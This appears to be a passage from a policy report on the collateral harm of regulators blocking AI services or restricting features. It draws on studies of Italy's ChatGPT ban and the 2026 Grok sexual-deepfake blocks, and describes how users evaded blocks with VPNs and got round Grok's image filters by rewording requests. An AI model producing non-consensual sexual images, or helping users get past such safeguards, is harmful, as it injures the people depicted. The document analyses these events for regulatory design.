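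In an invented example, a regulator is considering a 28-day block, as long as Italy went without ChatGPT. Without the service, each of its 2 million consumers loses $1 a day, each of its 20,000 businesses loses $500 a day and each of its 50 critical operators loses $50,000 a day. For the first five days, nobody has a substitute. After that, 80% of consumers, 60% of businesses and 20% of critical operators have found one.

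| Group | Number | Daily loss each | Group's daily loss, days 1–5 | Share without a substitute from day 6 | Group's daily loss, days 6–28 | Total over 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers | 2,000,000 | $1 | $2.0m | 20% | $0.4m | $19.2m |
| Businesses | 20,000 | $500 | $10.0m | 40% | $4.0m | $142.0m |
| Critical operators | 50 | $50,000 | $2.5m | 80% | $2.0m | $58.5m |
| All | | | $14.5m | | $6.4m | $219.7m |

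The first five days cost 5 × $14.5m = $72.5m and the other 23 cost 23 × $6.4m = $147.2m, so a third of the harm falls in the first five days, before anyone has switched.

In this example, consumers make up 99% of those affected but bear about 9% of the loss, while the 50 critical operators bear 27%. Overlooking 10 critical operators would throw off the estimated total loss about as much as overlooking 1.2 million consumers. It therefore makes sense to use the first phone calls to find the operators, even though the public argument about a block will probably be about consumers.

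The least reliable figure is probably the daily loss of a business. If it is $200 instead of $500, the total falls to $134.5m, and if it is $1,000, the total rises to $361.7m. The regulator should publish a low and a high estimate, and should distrust its analysis if they lead to different decisions.

The subscription price gives a minimum for the service's value to paying consumers, since someone who pays $20 a month presumably gets at least 67 cents of value a day. For businesses, the regulator can ask a sample of firms how many staff hours they would need to do the same work by hand, and what they would leave undone. The provider and the cloud hosts can each supply customer counts. Nobody has a ready figure for how fast customers find substitutes, so the regulator has to estimate it from earlier interruptions.

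Adding up losses along the supply chain risks double counting. If the dental practice stops paying its software company during the block, the company loses the fee but the practice saves it, so the regulator should subtract the fee from the practice's loss.

The formula also treats every dollar alike, although $500 a day may be trivial to an insurer and ruinous to a two-person firm. It leaves out the patient with the swollen jaw, who loses no money. The regulator should keep a separate list of anything that could injure someone and go through it case by case, because a dollar total can make a small chance of a death look negligible.

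### What the Italian studies measured

Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT are the best-measured case of a regulator cutting off an AI service. Because the loss was sudden and limited to Italy, researchers could compare how much people's work changed there with how much it changed in similar countries over the same days, a method called difference-in-differences. Most used GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, because it records the time of every public change.

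Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared over 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. They reported that Italian developers' output fell by about 50% in the first two business days after the ban, then recovered. They also found a rise in searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country, and in the use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. They suggested that developers had lost time getting around the ban.

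The 50% figure refers only to the chance that a developer would publish a software release (a finished version for others to download) on a given day. That chance fell by 1.2 percentage points from about 2.4%. The fall appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. The margin of error ranged from a drop of about 10% to one of about 90%, and three broader measures of activity showed no significant change.

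A year later the same two economists replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). They followed over 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for four working days before the ban and four after it, and found no significant overall effect on how much developers produced. Less experienced users (those who opened their accounts in 2017 or later) were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two business days after the ban, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Experienced users closed fewer issues (bug reports and requests for improvements).

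They attribute this to ChatGPT often giving wrong answers about code in 2023 and beginners being worse at noticing. They cite an experiment in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were incorrect and users overlooked the errors 39% of the time. They also acknowledge that ChatGPT may simply have been a distraction.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about beginners. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it, and matched the Italian users with foreign ones with similar records. Coding output fell by 6.4% during the ban. Among the quarter of users with the newest accounts, it fell by 15.2% and had not fully recovered four weeks after the service returned. More experienced users showed no significant fall. Developers also took up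 8.4% fewer new programming languages during the ban, though that result is statistically weaker.

Italian developers reviewed and discussed one another's work 9.6% more after the ban than before it. Bonabi and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT freed up time for this. The developers may also have been catching up on reviews they had put off.

### Why the studies disagree

Bonabi and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to time, since software takes weeks to build and a study that stops after four working days will miss slower effects. That explains only part of the difference, because their own weekly figures show output down by about 8% in the first week of the ban, which includes the four days in which Kreitmeir and Raschky found no overall change. Output was close to normal in the second and third weeks and fell again in the fourth.

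Kreitmeir and Raschky mostly recorded whether a developer did anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted how much. A developer who usually saves seven changes a day and drops to five looks unchanged in the first study and less productive in the second. This difference can't fully explain the conflicting results either, because Kreitmeir and Raschky got broadly similar results when they switched to counts.

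The two studies also define "less experienced" differently, as the newer half of accounts in one and the newest quarter in the other. Neither measures skill directly, so a 50-year-old programmer who joined GitHub in 2022 counts as less experienced in both.

The longer study is the better guide to the average loss because it covers the whole ban and has a much longer baseline. It remains unclear whether beginners gained or lost, so a regulator should not assume either. It should also ignore the 50% figure, which the researchers have since replaced.

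A regulator can use a result like 6.4% in the formula if it multiplies by the right number of people. Suppose a developer's work is worth $300 a day, so that 6.4% of it is about $19. The study averaged over all active developers in Italy, including those who had never opened ChatGPT, so the regulator has to multiply $19 by the number of all active developers. If only a quarter of them had used ChatGPT, and the ban did not affect the rest, each user's loss would have been four times as large, about $77 a day. Multiplying $19 by the number of users would then understate the harm by three quarters.

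### Effects on the stock market

Bertomeu and colleagues studied share prices, sorting Italian firms by how much of their staff's work ChatGPT could do or speed up. They then compared the exposed firms with similar ones elsewhere in Europe. The exposed Italian firms lost about 9% of their value during the ban. Small and new firms did worse than large, established ones, by about 7% according to a summary from WashU, Bertomeu's university. The value of the Italian market as a whole did not change significantly.

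Four weeks without a chatbot can hardly have directly cut the value of exposed firms by 9%. Shares often trade at ten to twenty times yearly profit, so 9% of the price is worth roughly one to two years of profit. Investors were more likely revising their view of how Italy would treat AI in future, and the share prices of exposed firms did not recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned. The 9% is evidence that a surprise order can make investors wary of a country, but it should not be counted in the collateral-harm total as a loss from 28 days without the service.

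Bertomeu and colleagues also studied financial analysts, who publish forecasts of company profits. Analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts who followed the same companies. Bid-ask spreads, the gaps between the prices at which traders will buy and sell a share, widened for Italian shares during the ban. Spreads tend to grow when traders fear that the other side knows more than they do. They widened most for firms that few analysts and large investors followed, and less for firms with many foreign shareholders, who still had ChatGPT. The published version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), also reports that forecasts became less accurate.

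These effects reached people who may never have used ChatGPT, such as a small investor selling shares at a slightly worse price. They would not appear on any list of the provider's customers, and the formula misses their losses. A regulator can do little more than note that this probably makes its total too low.

### Why 2023 is a weak guide to dependence now

ChatGPT was four months old when Italy lost access to it. Kreitmeir and Raschky put its users at about 100 million a week worldwide in November 2023, and the figure is now around 1.2 billion. People mostly typed questions into it by hand, and few firms can have rebuilt their work around it by then. The order also left other products running throughout, including GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types and also used OpenAI's technology. An order today that withdrew a model altogether would stop the products built on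 it too, and no Italian study measured that kind of loss.

Current models also make far fewer mistakes in code, so if beginners did better without ChatGPT in 2023 because it misled them, that gain has probably shrunk or disappeared.

Consumers now have more substitutes, however, which should reduce the harm from losing one chatbot. Bonabi and colleagues argue that Italians had no other general chatbot to turn to during the 2023 ban, because Google's Bard reached the European Union in July 2023 and Anthropic's Claude in May 2024. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that both were available during the ban, but the launch dates support Bonabi and colleagues. An Italian consumer who lost ChatGPT now could choose among several rivals of similar quality. So the 2023 results may well overstate the harm to a casual user today while understating it for a business that has built a model into its product.

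More recent evidence comes from outages, which interrupt services much as an order would, though usually only for hours. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of 5,868 incidents at 30 AI providers from January 2025 to October 2026. For 17 companies that develop models, it lists 709 disruptions that lasted between an hour and a day and would have affected software developers. These averaged under four hours.

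Wu then looked at people who write programs to trade cryptocurrency automatically. A public ledger records every new program and every trade, so he could measure the writing of programs separately from their use. On the day of an eight-hour disruption, the number of traders who released a new program on the Ethereum network fell to 67% of normal. It was at 66% two days later and rebounded on the third day. Existing programs kept trading as usual. They have to act within milliseconds, and a request to an AI model takes seconds, so they cannot depend on one while they trade.

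A regulator can therefore usefully ask businesses whether they use the model to build their product or whether the product uses the model while it runs. A firm that only builds with the model can absorb a short interruption as a delay, but its losses grow as deadlines pass. The dental practice's assistant needs the model while it runs, so it fails on the first message after the model is cut off. The formula assumes a constant daily loss, which for a firm that only builds with the model will probably be too high in a two-day block and too low in a two-month one.

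Outages also show that users keep some of the benefit of AI when it is unavailable. Wu cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues on customer-support staff who had used an AI assistant for several months. When it went down, they kept up their faster pace, apparently because they had learned from it.

The ten people in a South Korean study fared worse. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked frequent users, six of them students, to do without language models for four working days and keep a diary. They put tasks off, dropped them or settled for a lower standard. A private English teacher took so much longer to prepare materials that she had to rearrange her schedule or work overtime, and a junior programmer described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug". But some participants found that colleagues gave better help than the chatbot,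 and several felt that the work was more their own.

The study covered only ten people, chosen for their dependence on these tools, so it cannot show how common such trouble is. It may understate how bad the trouble gets for people like them, because they agreed to take part and knew when the study would end. One student said she would not have joined if she had had a coding assignment due that week, a choice users would not have under a regulator's order.

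Outages and diary studies don't show how many firms would still lack a replacement in the fourth week of a block, so the regulator has to ask the firms. Their answers may be too optimistic if they have never tried the replacement, or if it depends on the same suppliers as the blocked service. In November 2025 a fault at Cloudflare, which carries internet traffic for many websites, took down ChatGPT along with other services. When a hospital says it has a fallback, the regulator should ask whose model the fallback uses, which cloud host it runs on, and when staff last switched to it.

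## Blocking a service or withdrawing a model

Blocking a service usually causes more collateral harm than any other measure, but it is one of the few a regulator can take without the provider's help. Who loses access depends on where the regulator acts between the user and the model.

### What a block stops at each layer

When someone opens a chatbot's website, their device first gets the site's IP address, the number that identifies the machine to connect to, from a name server. This lookup system is called the domain name system (DNS), and most people use their internet company's name server. In a DNS block, the authority tells internet companies to stop their name servers from giving out that site's address. A company can do this within hours, and other websites keep working. But a user can get round the block in a minute by changing one setting to use a name server abroad, or by using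 a VPN.

An internet company can instead discard all traffic to the service's IP addresses. Users can't get around this by changing their name server, but they can with a VPN. This kind of block is riskier for bystanders because many services share addresses with unrelated websites, or rent them from a cloud host and can quickly move to new ones. When Russia's communications regulator tried to block the messaging app Telegram in April 2018, it blocked millions of addresses belonging to Amazon and Google. Unrelated businesses lost service, while Telegram kept changing addresses and stayed available to most of its users.

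Apple and Google can remove an app from their stores in one country. New users can't install it and existing users get no updates, but copies already on phones keep working, and so does the website. Payment companies can refuse to process subscriptions, search engines can stop listing the service, and advertising networks can stop sending it adverts. These steps reduce the provider's income and the number of new users, but people who already use the free version may not notice.

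The authority can also give its order to the provider. The provider can geoblock the service, which means refusing requests from IP addresses in that country, or withdraw the model from its own servers and from cloud hosts. A VPN defeats a geoblock that relies only on IP addresses, but a provider can also check billing addresses and company registrations, which an internet company never sees. After a full withdrawal, only people with a copy of the weights can still use the model. Both measures depend on the provider obeying the order.

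The layer at which a block is applied also decides whether consumers or businesses lose more. Home and mobile internet companies carry out a DNS block, but the program that reads messages for the dental practice runs on a rented server, perhaps in another country, and its requests to the model do not pass through those companies. During such a block, the patient with the swollen jaw would still get an answer, but the receptionist could not open the same company's chatbot at her desk.

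| Where the authority acts | A consumer using the chatbot | A firm whose product calls the model through the API |
|---|---|---|
| Name servers | Loses access unless she changes a setting or uses a VPN | Usually unaffected |
| IP addresses | Loses access unless she uses a VPN | Affected if its server is in the country |
| App stores | Keeps the app she has, but cannot install it on a new phone | Unaffected |
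| Payments, search and advertising | Cannot subscribe, but can use the free version | May be unable to pay its bill |
| The provider, for one country | Loses access unless she uses a VPN | Loses access if the order covers API customers |
| The provider, withdrawing a model everywhere | Gets whichever model the provider offers instead | Gets errors until it changes model |

In the hypothetical 28-day block, businesses and critical operators bore most of the loss. A DNS block would have avoided much of it, because firms that use the API could still reach the model. For the same reason, it would do little good if the fault were in the model.

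### Who may order a block

In the UK, the communications regulator, Ofcom, must ask a court to block a service. Under the *Online Safety Act 2023*, it can seek two kinds of order, which it calls business disruption measures. A service restriction order requires other companies, such as payment companies, search engines and advertising networks, to stop helping all or part of the service. An access restriction order requires internet companies or app stores to impede access from the UK. Ofcom can ask for this second order only if a service restriction order has failed to prevent significant harm or would probably fail to.

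The court must find that the provider has broken a legal duty, that the breach is continuing, and that the order is proportionate to the risk of harm. It must take into account the rights of UK users, the provider, and the companies that would carry out the order. Every order needs an end date. An access restriction order must also interfere as little as possible with users' access to other internet services, which would rule out anything like the Russian block of Telegram.

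Ofcom can go to court before making even a provisional finding if the risk of harm is serious enough. *OFCOM's powers and duties in relation to regulated services* (2024), the part of the Act on enforcement, also allows interim orders where a breach is only likely.

The requirement of a continuing breach has already stopped Ofcom from getting a block. The case concerned a suicide forum, run by a US provider, that a charity has linked to more than 130 deaths in the UK. The forum introduced a geoblock in July 2025, but UK users could still reach it through a mirror site, a copy at another address, according to MLex's *Platforms must actively maintain geoblocks to comply with law, UK regulator says* (2025). In May 2026 Ofcom found the provider in breach, fined it £950,000 and warned that it was preparing to ask for a court order.

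The forum then closed a gap that had let registered UK users log in without a VPN. Ofcom (2026) explained in July that it now had no continuing breach to show a court. The Act does not provide for an order that would take effect automatically if the forum dropped its geoblock. The provider had not paid the fine, but non-payment alone is not a ground for blocking. Ofcom and the government are reviewing whether to strengthen these powers.

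The threat of a block did work here, as credible threats often do in sanctions. It worked because UK law lets a provider shut out UK users instead of making its service safe for them. Few people will object when a suicide forum does this, but an AI provider could do it too. The dental practice would then lose its assistant without any court having weighed the practice's interests, because the provider itself had cut it off. A regulator that threatens a block should therefore estimate the harm of the provider leaving, even if it never expects to apply for the order.

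The European Union's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms and other internet intermediaries, makes blocking harder still. Article 51, reproduced in Prighter's *Powers of Digital Services Coordinators* (2025), gives the power to seek a block to the national regulator responsible for the provider. The regulator must first exhaust its other powers, and the breach must still be causing serious harm. It must then require the provider's management to draw up and carry out an action plan. If the plan fails, and the breach involves a crime that threatens people's lives or safety, the regulator can ask a judge to restrict access for four weeks.

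Before going to the judge, the regulator must give interested parties at least two weeks to comment, unless it is acting at the European Commission's request. Anyone who can show a legitimate interest may take part in the court case. That could include a software company that would lose its supplier, if it hears about the case in time.

The judge can allow extensions of four weeks each, up to a fixed number. The regulator may extend the restriction only if the provider still hasn't acted and the restriction does not unduly limit access to lawful information. In judging this, it must consider how many users the restriction affects and whether they have adequate alternatives. These are two of the four terms in the collateral-harm formula, so a regulator that has already estimated collateral harm has most of the evidence it needs.

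Both laws mainly regulate platforms, and it is not obvious how they apply to a chatbot. In January 2026 Ofcom was investigating the social network X over images made with Grok, a chatbot developed by X's sister company xAI and built into X's site. Ofcom was still assessing whether xAI itself might have breached the Act (Ofcom, 2026). *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system and so falls under X's European duties, although none of X's three annual risk reports assessed it. The EU's AI Act contains a separate power to withdraw a model.

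### How three countries blocked Grok

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users found that Grok would edit photos of real people to undress them or put them in sexual poses. Grok at times produced thousands of these images an hour, according to heise online's *Sexual deepfakes*. Most showed women, and some showed children. Vergnolle reports at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images.

Malaysia's communications regulator, the MCMC, sent X and xAI notices on 3 and 8 January demanding effective safeguards (TechNode Global, 2026). X's replies on 7 and 9 January mostly described how users could report images. The MCMC objected that X had ignored the risks in the tool's design, according to the national news agency Bernama. By then X had limited image generation to paying users, which critics said did not solve the problem.

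On 10 January, Indonesia became the first country to block Grok, and its communications minister, Meutya Hafid, called non-consensual sexual deepfakes a serious violation of human rights and dignity (Berry, 2026, *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*). Malaysia followed on 11 January, saying the block would last until X had effective safeguards. Initial findings in both countries were that Grok had no effective way to stop users making pornography from real photos (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

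The Philippines announced its block on 15 January and treated the undressing function as a cybercrime, classed as online sexual abuse of children. The telecoms regulator directed internet companies to carry out the block, according to FEU Advocate's *PH restores Grok access after ban over AI-generated sexual content*.

All three governments could act within days because they had blocked websites before. The Lowy Institute's *What the Grok bans in Southeast Asia tell us about AI governance* points out that they had long restricted sites over pornography, gambling and illegal sales, and that the Grok bans applied existing laws to a new kind of harm.

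| Country | Block began | Access restored | Length | What the company promised, as officials described it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 10 January | 1 February | 22 days | A written commitment to concrete steps against misuse |
| Malaysia | 11 January | 23 January | 12 days | Additional preventive and safety measures, which X said it had put in place |
| Philippines | 16 January | 21 January | 5 days | No more image manipulation, and no pornographic content |

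The Philippine start date comes from ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026). ContentAsia also reports that Indonesia restored access by 26 January, but the ministry's announcement came later. MARKETECH APAC (2026) reported that the ministry's director general, Alexander Sabar, explained the terms on 31 January, and the state news agency ANTARA reported on 1 February that the ministry had begun to restore access.

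The blocks were incomplete from the start. eWeek's *Grok AI Still Operational in Indonesia and Malaysia Despite Ban* (2026) attributes this to the governments' reliance on DNS blocking, which users evaded with VPNs or by changing their name server. Some reports suggested that Indonesia had blocked only the app and not the website. Grok also kept answering on X, where its account told one user that the Malaysian block was "pretty lightweight". Those replies travel over X's own connections, so an internet service provider probably could not have stopped them without blocking all of X, which would have cut off many people who had never used Grok.

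The promises that ended the blocks were vaguer than the Garante's list for OpenAI. Philippine officials gave two accounts of what xAI had agreed to. In Reuters' *Philippines to restore access to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes* (2026), the cybercrime centre said that Grok would "no longer use any content manipulation", which would mean removing image editing. The news agency AFP reported a promise to adapt Grok to the local market by excluding all pornographic content, which would keep image editing but filter the results. The two promises would require different engineering and different compliance tests.

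Philippine officials said they had checked xAI's safeguards. Malaysia's regulator met X on 21 January and lifted its restriction two days later, after X confirmed the new measures, according to The Vibes' *MCMC lifts Grok access restrictions on X platform* (2026). Indonesia described its decision as conditional and reserved the right to suspend Grok again. That precaution is useful because officials can later judge X against its written commitment.

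### What the blocks achieved

By 15 January, X had said it would stop Grok's account on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, anywhere in the world. The announcement came within five days of the first block, but other governments were also pressing X. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January, gave it until 9 January to explain itself and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. The European Union, France and India had also complained. Nobody outside X can tell how much each of these contributed to the decision.

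The Philippine block came after the announcement, so it cannot have been a cause. The Indonesian and Malaysian blocks could have been, though X's two rounds of replies to Malaysia suggest that it was not much worried about Malaysian law until other countries joined in. The large markets probably mattered more. On 19 January the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported a threat of a Europe-wide ban, which would put far more revenue at risk than losing the three countries that blocked Grok. But the blocks may have made that threat easier to believe.

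The UK benefited from the same worldwide change without cutting off any users, which is a point in favour of investigating with a credible power to block in reserve. The outcome depended on the provider wanting to stay in the market, and probably on other countries having already shown that governments would act.

The blocks seem to have had more influence on the local promises. Malaysia had asked for safeguards twice and received a description of the reporting system, then got new measures within two weeks of blocking Grok. Still, X may simply have pointed to the changes it was making everywhere.

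The blocks were a weak constraint on Grok, since the people most determined to make such images could easily get around them. They worked better as a signal. An observer quoted by Fortune (2026) took them as a sign that governments were less willing to tolerate companies that release a product first and fix it later.

The fixes did not end the problem. In October The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited a Reuters investigation in which Grok still produced sexualised images on request, even when users said the people shown had not consented. The article does not give the dates or locations of the tests, so the results do not prove that X broke its word to any of the three countries. But they suggest that officials who restored access within days of a company's assurance had little chance to find out whether the safeguards would last.

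The slower route has not yet produced a decision. Ofcom had not decided its investigation of X by mid-October, nine months after opening it, and the European Commission's investigation was still open in early December.

### The case for blocking

The case for blocking is strongest when a harm is severe, ongoing and irreversible. A sexual image of a child, once posted, can spread beyond the reach of any later order. If Grok had gone on making even a thousand sexualised images an hour, it would have made another 336,000 during a two-week consultation like the one in the Digital Services Act. The regulator has to compare the collateral harm it expects from blocking with the harm it would permit by waiting. For a photo of somebody undressed without consent, the harm from waiting is hard to put in dollars, and it falls on people who may never have used the service.

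A block also works against a provider that will not cooperate or that the law cannot reach. The suicide forum has ignored its fine, and Ofcom would need help from foreign courts or agencies to collect it, but UK internet companies must obey a UK court. Filtering and removing search links also need no cooperation from the provider. Ofcom has told internet companies that net neutrality rules, which require them to treat traffic equally, do not stop them from adding suicide material to the filters they offer customers, and major search engines have removed links to the forum.

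Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025, while an estimated 83.5 million people were using the chatbot each month by the end of the year, according to Vergnolle. A team that small would need time to carry out an order to build proper safeguards. Switching off image editing alone would have been the better measure, but only X and xAI could do that. Traffic to Grok is encrypted, so an internet service provider can't tell a request to undress a classmate from a question about homework. When the AI provider refuses to separate the two, the authority has to block both or neither.

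A block that is easy to evade can still protect people who are themselves at risk. Someone in despair who finds that the suicide forum will not load may not look for a VPN, and Ofcom thinks the geoblock now keeps out the vast majority of UK users. Easy evasion is a stronger objection in the Grok case, because the users who made sexual images of other people were a danger to someone else and had a reason to take a minute to change a setting.

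### The case against blocking

A block can affect the wrong people, because it disrupts users more the more careful they are about the law. A person who wants to harass an ex-girlfriend will get round it, but a school, an insurer or a hospital will not use a VPN to evade a government order. The rise in Italian searches for VPNs suggests that some lawful users will evade a block too, and they may use a free VPN that sells their browsing records.

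Users may also move to something worse. According to the Lowy Institute article, a ban in one country can push harmful content into less regulated places. Websites for undressing people in photos were already operating before the Grok scandal, and Ofcom had fined one of them for weak age checks. People can also run open-weight image models on their own computers, with no filter and no record of what they make. A block on Grok stops neither. It does remove a tool that was free to try and posted its results on a large social network, and that convenience probably has a large effect on the number of casual offenders.

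Substitutes therefore reduce a block's harm to lawful users, but they also let people doing harm carry on elsewhere. Grok was a fairly good candidate for sparing lawful users, because anyone who wanted help with a letter could use a rival chatbot, but a poor one for stopping harm. Before ordering a block, a regulator should test how long it takes to do the forbidden thing with the service's nearest competitors. If it takes a few minutes, the block needs some other justification, such as putting pressure on the provider.

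By contrast, withdrawing a model with a dangerous ability that no other model has could remove the danger almost completely. It could also do the most collateral harm, because firms that chose the model for its unusual abilities would have no equivalent to switch to.

The harm also depends on how many people lose access, and nobody appears to have measured that for the three Grok blocks. A DNS block that most users evade harms few of them and protects few people. Authorities that tighten the block, by blocking IP addresses or ordering app stores to act, increase both the harm and the protection. Ofcom calls blocking a significant intervention because it affects the availability of services and information, and says it will use the power only where proportionate.

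### Deleting a model

A court or regulator can go further than withdrawal and make the provider destroy a model. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has obtained such orders in settlements. In 2021 the photo-storage company Everalbum agreed to delete face-recognition models built from customers' photos. In 2022 the diet company WW accepted a court order to destroy algorithms built from data its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission.

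Deleting the model suits cases where the provider broke the law in its use of training data, because a fine or a block leaves the provider with a model it built unlawfully. Vergnolle mentions accusations that xAI trained Grok on child sexual abuse material. If a court found the accusations true, a block in one country would leave the model unchanged.

Everalbum and WW had used their models in their own products, so few other businesses can have depended on them. Deleting a general model that thousands of firms have built on would affect far more businesses, and the provider might need months to train a replacement. Unlike a fine, a deleted model could not be returned if the provider won on appeal. Appeals can also be slow. The Court of Rome took 16 months to annul the Garante's fine against OpenAI. A safer order would make the provider stop using the model and keep one sealed copy until all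 appeals are over, then delete it.

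## Restricting a single feature

Unlike an internet company, an AI provider can read every request to its chatbot, so it can refuse some and answer the rest. An order requiring this should harm dependent users much less than blocking the chatbot entirely, though how much less depends on where the provider puts the restriction.

### Where a provider can switch a function off

Suppose a man uploads a colleague's photo to a chatbot and asks it to put her in a bikini. Before the request reaches any model, the provider can check whether he has a paid account, his age, and the country his IP address suggests. An input filter, usually a small model trained to sort requests, can then examine the text and photo. If the request passes, the chatbot sends it to a separate image model, an add-on that programmers call a tool and that the provider can disconnect. An output filter can inspect the resulting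 picture before the man sees it.

| Where the provider acts | What lawful users lose | How a determined user gets round it |
|---|---|---|
| Account tier (paying users only) | Free users lose the function | Pays |
| Age gate | Adults who cannot or will not prove their age lose the function | Gives a false birthday or borrows an account |
| Location limit | Everyone in the country loses the function | Uses a VPN |
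| Input filter | Some requests that resemble forbidden ones fail | Rewords the request |
| Tool access | Everyone loses the tool | Uses another product |
| Output filter | Some harmless pictures never appear | Tries again until one gets through |

Disconnecting the tool is the most reliable of these measures, but it also affects the most lawful users. An estate agent could no longer brighten a photo of a kitchen, for example, while the dental practice's assistant would keep working because it reads only text.

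Filters let users such as estate agents keep the feature, but they miss some abusive requests and block some legitimate ones. The Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a non-profit that investigates online abuse, looked at 1,625 requests that X users made to Grok in one hour on 7 January 2026. More than half used similar or repeated wording that served only to undress or degrade someone, and CIR's *Grok'd* argues that platforms could block such phrases without much effect on other users. That seems too hopeful, because CIR found the requests partly by searching for keywords, which favours repetitive wording, and people reword a request once it stops working. Filters could also block a swimwear shop that wants to see its own hired model in a bikini, since its request would use much the same words.

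Account, age and location limits only change who can use a function. They suit harms to the user, such as a child seeing pornography. They do little for a woman whose colleague uses the function to make a fake nude image of her, since she is no better off if he is an adult with a paid subscription.

All these controls run on the provider's servers, outside the model, so someone who downloads open weights gets the model without them. Developers can also train a model to refuse certain requests, but anyone with the weights can train it further until it stops refusing. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reported that at least two of the most-visited websites for undressing people in photos send the pictures to a model they label as Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba. If a regulator ordered Alibaba to filter its own chatbot, a site running a downloaded copy of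 the model would be unaffected. The regulator would have to act against the sites or the companies that host them.

### The lending limits of 2014

The nearest equivalent in sanctions to restricting a single feature is the sectoral limit. In July 2014, after Russia seized Crimea, the US Treasury forbade Americans to lend money for more than 90 days to several large Russian banks and energy companies, or to buy new shares in the banks. Most other business stayed lawful, so customers could still pay bills through the banks. In September the Treasury cut the limit for the banks to 30 days.

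Any lender could check a loan against this rule without asking what the money was for. The Treasury also applied it to companies in which the named firms held half or more of the shares, because a parent company could otherwise borrow through a subsidiary. A feature order should likewise let an engineer tell whether a given output breaks it, and prevent the provider from moving the function to a sister product.

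Russian firms could try to avoid the lending limits by looking for lenders in countries that had not joined the sanctions. Users who lose a feature can similarly go to a rival provider or an open-weight model. However, the Treasury gave its orders to American lenders and needed nothing from the Russian banks, whereas a feature order depends on the provider to carry it out.

### X's limits on Grok

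In August 2025 xAI added a "spicy mode" to Grok's own website that let users generate nude images of adults. On X, people requested images by tagging the @Grok account in a public reply, and the account posted the results publicly. On 31 December Elon Musk, who controls both companies, shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. The account posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds in the nine days to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

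On 9 January, X limited image generation through the @Grok account to paying users. On 14 January, its safety team said it had stopped the account from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and DW reported that this applied to paying users too. X also said it would stop all users from generating images of people in bikinis or underwear where such images are illegal, both through the @Grok account and in Grok inside X (Channels TV (2026)). Gizmodo called the announcement confusing, because the rules differed depending on whether a user tagged the account or opened the Grok tab.

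X did this under threat, without being ordered to. Several governments were pressing it, including California, which announced an investigation the same day, PBS reported. None had specified which requests X must refuse. X therefore decided for itself which images to forbid and which ways of accessing the feature to limit, and both decisions left gaps.

### How far the number of images fell

Conger and colleagues estimated in the *New York Times* that the account posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in the nine days before the limits, at least 41% of everything it posted in that time. They used one AI model to find pictures of women among 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January and another to judge whether those pictures were sexual, then checked a selection by hand.

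The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made from 29 December to 8 January. Its AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of the sampled images as sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The sample also included 101 sexualised images of children, some or all of which may be among the 12,995, and from these the group estimated that Grok made 23,000 such images.

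Because the sample is so large, the sampling error on the 3 million figure is only about 1% in either direction. The figure for children depends on 101 pictures, so sampling error alone would allow anything from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The larger number depends more on the definition than on sampling error. The group counted men as well as women, and anyone in underwear or swimwear, so a picture like Musk's would qualify. Nobody outside X could tell which of the people shown had consented.

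Evidence about the effect of the limits comes from AI Forensics, a European non-profit. Its first report, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), examined 20,000 images that the account generated between 25 December and 1 January, collected without filtering by content. It found people in minimal attire in 53% of the images, and four-fifths of those people were women. By 13 and 14 January the share of such images had fallen below 10%, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (AI Forensics, 2026).

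X announced its technical limits late on 14 January, so most of the second sample must predate the announcement. The limits may already have been working, since X described them as in place. The paywall cannot easily explain the fall in the share of images showing people in minimal attire. Verified users, who mostly pay, made 22% of the images before 9 January and virtually all of them afterwards. Excluding everyone else would reduce the number of images but leave that share near half, unless paying users had always asked for different things.

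The number of images showing people in minimal attire probably fell further than their share. If verified users kept making as many images as before, Grok made 22 images in mid-January for every 100 it made in late December. About two of those 22 showed someone in minimal attire, compared with 53 of the earlier 100. That is a large effect for a restriction that left the rest of Grok running.

Anyone who wanted to humiliate a woman could easily get round X's definition by asking for a different garment. According to Conger and colleagues, the account then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

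The larger gap was that the limits did not cover Grok's own website and app. AI Forensics looked at 2,000 user conversations with Grok on 19 January and found that the overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity. Some images appeared to show minors, and the group reported them to the French authorities. The sample shows that Grok could still produce sexual content five days after X's announcement, though not what share of all Grok use was sexual. CIR found that the website required no login or proof of age, and a CIR staff member used it to alter a childhood photo of themselves so that they appeared in a bikini.

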